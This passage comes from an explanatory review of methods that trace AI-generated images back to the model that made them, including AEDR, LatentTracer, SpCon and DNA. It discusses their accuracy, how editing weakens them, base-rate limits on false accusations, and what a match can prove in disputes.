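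In the paper's example using SDXL's autoencoder, one of SDXL's own images had losses of 0.000306 and 0.000213, a ratio of about 1.4. An outside image had losses of 0.00164 and 0.00047, a ratio of about 3.5. Chao Wang and colleagues call the two losses for a model's own image "nearly identical", which somewhat overstates their similarity here, but the two images' ratios are clearly different.

The ratio is still a little too high for detailed pictures and too low for plain ones, so AEDR multiplies it by a measure of how uniform the image is:

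t′ = t × H, with H = Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|).

P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs whose grey levels are i and j, on a scale of 32 levels. In a flat image, all neighbours are equal and H is 1. If every pair differed by one level, H would be 0.5. A detailed picture has a lower H, which reduces its score.

AEDR's accuracy averaged 95.1% against images from other models and 96.9% against photos. On FLUX it was 96.8% accurate without the texture correction and very slightly less accurate with it. The correction helped most on v2-1, where it raised accuracy from 90.6% to 99.7%. Most of AEDR's advantage over LatentTracer therefore comes from the ratio, which is itself a form of calibration. AEDR divides by the same model's loss on a nearly identical image, whereas RONAN divides by an unrelated model's loss. This is stronger evidence for the second half of the group's explanation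 than RONAN's failure is against it. It also supports the idea of a natural watermark, because the decoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 evidently leave a trace that LatentTracer couldn't detect from the raw loss.

The 95.1% is probably slightly too high. AEDR sets its threshold from 500 of the model's own images, but Chao Wang and colleagues chose how strict to make it separately for each model, partly by looking at accuracy on the test images. The effect is likely small, since average accuracy varied by at most 1.1 percentage points across the settings they list for any one model. AEDR also wrongly attributed 117 of SDXL's 500 images to FLUX, and on Kandinsky it was about ten percentage points less accurate than LatentTracer. The group blames Kandinsky's autoencoder, which rounds latents to a fixed list of values and so adds further error to each copy.

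AEDR only needs to run the encoder and decoder, without computing gradients, so a company could let an outside inspector use it without handing over the weights. It is also much faster than LatentTracer, taking 0.27 seconds per image on v1-5 compared with 29.85 on the same hardware, and about 1% of LatentTracer's time across all eight models.

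## What a match proves about where an image came from

Wang and colleagues propose three uses for RONAN. A company that suspects someone has stolen its model could have an inspector check whether a suspicious image came from that model. Police could check whether a harmful image came from a model belonging to a particular user. The owner of a model could also expose people who present the model's output as their own photographs or paintings.

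In the May 2023 preprint, Wang and colleagues expected the method to be especially useful where copyright in a generated image "should belong to the model owner, rather than the user". They dropped this from the NeurIPS version, where they point out that a match doesn't settle who owns the image, because the people who supplied the training data, trained the model and wrote the prompt may all have a claim. They call the result a reference for such disputes "instead of a definitive conclusion".

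The correction is sensible, but it only covers ownership. Both versions still suggest using a match in lawsuits over stolen models and as a reference for criminal evidence. Whether a match is suitable for those uses depends on what it identifies.

### A decoder, not a person

In the theft case, a correct match shows that somebody used a copy of the model, but not who used it or whether they had permission. If the company has paying customers, their images will match too, so the company would need other evidence, such as logs showing that no customer generated the image.

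The police example assumes that a model belongs to one user, but Wang and colleagues put the number of Stable Diffusion users at more than 10 million, and a match with a public version rules out very few of them. A match would narrow the search if the suspect had a private model, such as a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on their own pictures. However, such versions often keep the original autoencoder, and Wang and colleagues leave distinguishing models that share an autoencoder to future work.

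Chao Wang's group measured how much this matters for SpCon, its newest method, which also relies on the autoencoder. The group used three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Medium, Large and Large Turbo) whose autoencoders are byte-for-byte identical. SpCon's AUROC for telling Medium from Large was between 0.50 and 0.55, little better than chance. For pairs that included Turbo, it was between 0.65 and 0.77, probably because Turbo's images differ somewhat in their overall statistics.

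A match also doesn't show that a model invented the scene. In the test on different types of autoencoder, LatentTracer matched nearly all the real photos that had only passed through the decoder. That is a success at identifying which decoder produced the pixels. But many AI editing tools also encode a photo, change part of the latent and decode the result, so a genuine photograph with one object removed might match as well. This is a serious problem when the method is used to investigate plagiarism, because the accused may be a photographer who only lightly edited a picture.

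### Telling close relatives apart

In *DNA*, Chao Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify the exact model rather than only its decoder. They group models with the same or highly compatible autoencoders into families, then use AEDR, with a separate threshold for each family, to find which family an image came from. If the image matches exactly one family, they search for the model within it. If it matches none or several, they treat the source as unknown.

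The second stage compares the networks that produce the latents. It encodes the image to a latent z₀ and mixes in random noise ε to get

z_t = a_t z₀ + b_t ε,

where a_t and b_t set the proportions at noise level t. Each model in the family then receives this noisy latent and a caption c, which a separate captioning model has written. Its error is

e = ‖u_t − f(z_t, t, c)‖²,

where f is the model's prediction and u_t is the correct answer to the problem the model was trained on. For a diffusion model, that answer is the noise itself. The method averages the error over several random draws, adjusts for the fact that some models have higher errors in general, and picks the model with the lowest score. The hope is that a model predicts best on images it made. As Chao Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees this for any individual image.

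They tested DNA on 24 models in six families, together with photos and images from other generators. It gave the right final answer 89.11% of the time, counting "unknown" as the right answer for the photos and the other generators' images. The strongest alternative did much worse, even with DNA's second stage added.

So the variants leave different traces, but the second stage always picks a model from its list. If the image came from a private version that isn't on the list, DNA will at best reject it by accident in the first stage, and will otherwise attribute it to a related public model. DNA is therefore better suited to checking which public model somebody used, for example in a licensing dispute, than to finding an unknown suspect. The comparison would be much more useful if police had already seized the suspect's computer and could add the private model to the list.

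### What editing does to the evidence

People often compress, resize or crop an image before it ends up in a dispute. Wang and colleagues tested LatentTracer on edited images, with Stable Diffusion v2-base as the inspected model and v1-5 as the source of images the inspected model had not generated. Accuracy on unedited images was about 98%.

| Edit | Accuracy at the mildest setting | Accuracy at the strongest setting |
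|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 96.5% (quality 95) | 89.3% (quality 50) |
| Random noise | 97.4% (standard deviation 0.01) | 80.7% (0.05) |
| Higher contrast | 95.5% (factor 1.10) | 79.8% (1.50) |
| Blur | 96.3% (size 1) | 78.4% (size 3) |
| Higher brightness | 92.6% (factor 1.25) | 81.9% (1.50) |
| Higher saturation | 97.4% (factor 1.25) | 84.8% (2.50) |

Wang and co-authors argue that LatentTracer still works on edited images as long as their quality is satisfactory. They measure this with SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical, and treat anything below 0.9 as a significant alteration. Accuracy stays above 90% down to about that level. But raising the contrast by a quarter, which many people do on purpose, already lowers SSIM to 0.87 and accuracy to 89.3%.

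The test was also fairly easy, because LatentTracer had no false positives on this pair of models to begin with. If all the errors at the strongest noise setting were misses, it failed to recognise about 39% of the model's own images. The paper lists cropping among its edits but reports no results for it.

Chao Wang and colleagues tested cropping and 11 other types of edit on seven models. LatentTracer's average AUROC was 0.77 on unedited images, 0.69 after light JPEG compression and 0.55 after trimming an eighth off the width and height and enlarging the rest to the original size. These averages include five newer models that it traces poorly even before any edits. Flipping the image lowered the AUROC to 0.56, although a flip only rearranges pixels and loses no information. This is probably because the decoder isn't symmetric, so there may be no latent that decodes to the exact mirror image.

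SpCon is meant to work even after such edits. Like AEDR, it passes the image through the autoencoder twice, but it compares the changes from the two passes separately at 16 levels of detail in each of three colour channels, which gives 48 numbers. It then checks how well these numbers fit those of known images from the inspected model, including edited copies. Two of its three versions also check how well they fit those of images from elsewhere.

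The group also uploaded images to Telegram, WeChat and Facebook and downloaded them again. For each method and model, they set one threshold in advance that allowed at most 1% false positives on a calibration set. The table gives the share of the inspected model's own images that each method then found. Average false positive rates in these tests were about 1.1% or lower.

| Method | Unedited | Edited | Social platforms |
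|---|---|---|---|
| LatentTracer | 27% | 4% | 0.2% |
| AEDR | 75% | 22% | 16% |
| SpCon, inspected model's images only | 70% | 18% | 9% |
| SpCon, with unrelated outside sources | 96% | 46% | 40% |
| SpCon, with the outside sources used in the test | 99.8% | 69% | 66% |

For LatentTracer, 0.2% is about four of 2,100 images. A threshold chosen with hindsight for each platform would have found only 2.3%. If an image from social media fails to match a model, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't make it.

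SpCon is a large improvement, but its best version has already been given other images from every source it has to rule out, which brings back some of the trouble with candidate lists. The version that uses unrelated outside sources is a fairer test for images of unknown origin, and it misses 60% of the images from social platforms.

Tracing is harder still when an image has been edited several times. The best version's AUROC fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. Someone who saves a picture, crops it and posts it again could easily make that many changes without trying to hide anything. Researchers have also deliberately fooled related detectors, and Wang and co-authors acknowledge that an attacker may be able to evade LatentTracer, though they expect this would greatly reduce image quality.

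### How often a flag is right

Accuracy on equal numbers of own and outside images can make a test look more convincing than it is. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 images, of which 100 came from the inspected model. If T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and π the share of images that came from the model, the share of flags that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

In Wang and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion v1-5 against SDXL, LatentTracer had a true positive rate of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 17%. At those rates, if 100 images came from v1-5 and 9,900 came from SDXL, it would correctly flag about 95 images and wrongly flag 1,683, so only about 5% of its flags would be right.

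The results on real photos look better. With v2-base as the inspected model, the detection rate was 97.4% and the false positive rate was 1.2%. That gives about 97 correct flags and 119 wrong ones, so 45% of the flags would be correct. But Chao Wang's group later retested the same model on different photos and found a false positive rate of 5.8%. At that rate, about 15% of the flags would be correct.

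LatentTracer accepted none of v1-5's 500 images when the inspected model was v2-base, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, nearly four in ten of the images it flagged would still have come from somewhere else.

A match is much more conclusive when there is already a reason to suspect the model. If other evidence makes it equally likely that an image came from v2-base or is a real photo, a match at the original rates raises the probability that it came from v2-base to about 99%. If the image is equally likely to have come from v1-5 or SDXL, a match raises the probability of v1-5 to only 85%. So a match makes more sense as support for an existing suspicion than as a way of searching the internet for a model's output, and the inspector has to say what the alternative source is.

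In *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure. They fix the false positive rate at 1% and ask how many of the model's own images a method finds. Most of their models are autoregressive and represent each piece of an image as a token that stands for an entry in a fixed codebook.

This is a better test of LatentTracer on autoregressive models than the original test on reconstructed photos. For LlamaGen, LatentTracer found 80.7% to 99.0% of the images, depending on the outside source. For Taming, an older model, the range was 36.4% to 87.4%. For RAR it was 0% to 26.9%, and for VAR 0.1% to 15.4%. The claim that LatentTracer works on autoregressive models is therefore right for some of them and badly wrong for others.

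VQ-Diffusion, which isn't autoregressive but also uses a codebook, gave an odd result. LatentTracer found 93.6% to 98.6% of its images here, but scored only 54.4% accuracy on the same model in the AEDR retest. The threshold could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues set it to give 1% false positives, whereas LatentTracer's own rule sets it using only the inspected model's images. If the threshold is responsible, the losses may separate the images well even though LatentTracer's rule puts the cutoff in the wrong place.

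Zhao and co-authors' method trains the encoder further on images from the inspected model until it closely recovers what went into the decoder. For most models, it then checks how close the recovered values are to the codebook entries, since values recovered from an image built from those entries should match them almost exactly. The method found at least 99% of the images in every comparison but one, where it found 85.6%. On RAR, a version trained on edited copies still found 80.5% to 99.2% of the images across seven kinds of edit, while LatentTracer found less than 5%.

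They conclude that their method has "a very low risk of making false accusations". That seems too strong for a 1% false positive rate. In the example of 10,000 images, the method would flag about 100 images correctly and 99 wrongly. It separates the images so cleanly that a stricter threshold might well remove most of the wrong flags. Showing this would take far more than the 1,000 images they used from each outside source.

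### Who can run the test

RONAN and LatentTracer need the model's weights, so the inspector has to be the owner or someone the owner trusts, unless the weights are public, in which case it can be anyone. In the plagiarism example in Wang and co-authors' May preprint, an inspector checks entries to an art competition or exam against open models, which any organiser could do. In the NeurIPS text, Midjourney's owner instead checks whether an image came from Midjourney, so an organiser would need the owner's help.

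A model's owner can run the test but may have a stake in the outcome, especially in a lawsuit over that model. The other side may want an independent check, and the owner may not want to hand over the weights. AEDR and SpCon make a compromise easier because an outside expert can use them without receiving the weights. Under the 2026 marking rules, many owners will also have a watermark to check first, and would need these methods mainly for older images or ones whose watermarks are gone.

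An inspector without access to the model can still train a classifier on sample images. OCC-CLIP, which Fengyuan Liu and colleagues published in 2024, trains a small classifier on features from CLIP, a network that links images with text. For their comparison, Chao Wang and colleagues trained it on 50 images from the inspected model and 50 photos. Its average AUROC was 0.67 on unedited images, ranging from 0.53 for Stable Diffusion v1-5 to 0.81 for PixArt-α. Editing hardly affected the score, which was still 0.66 on images from the social platforms. Doubling the number of samples and adding edited copies raised that to 0.69, well below the 0.90 that AEDR reached with access to the autoencoder. DE-FAKE, another classifier trained on samples, used 80,000 training images for attribution, which may be more than an outsider can collect from a closed model.
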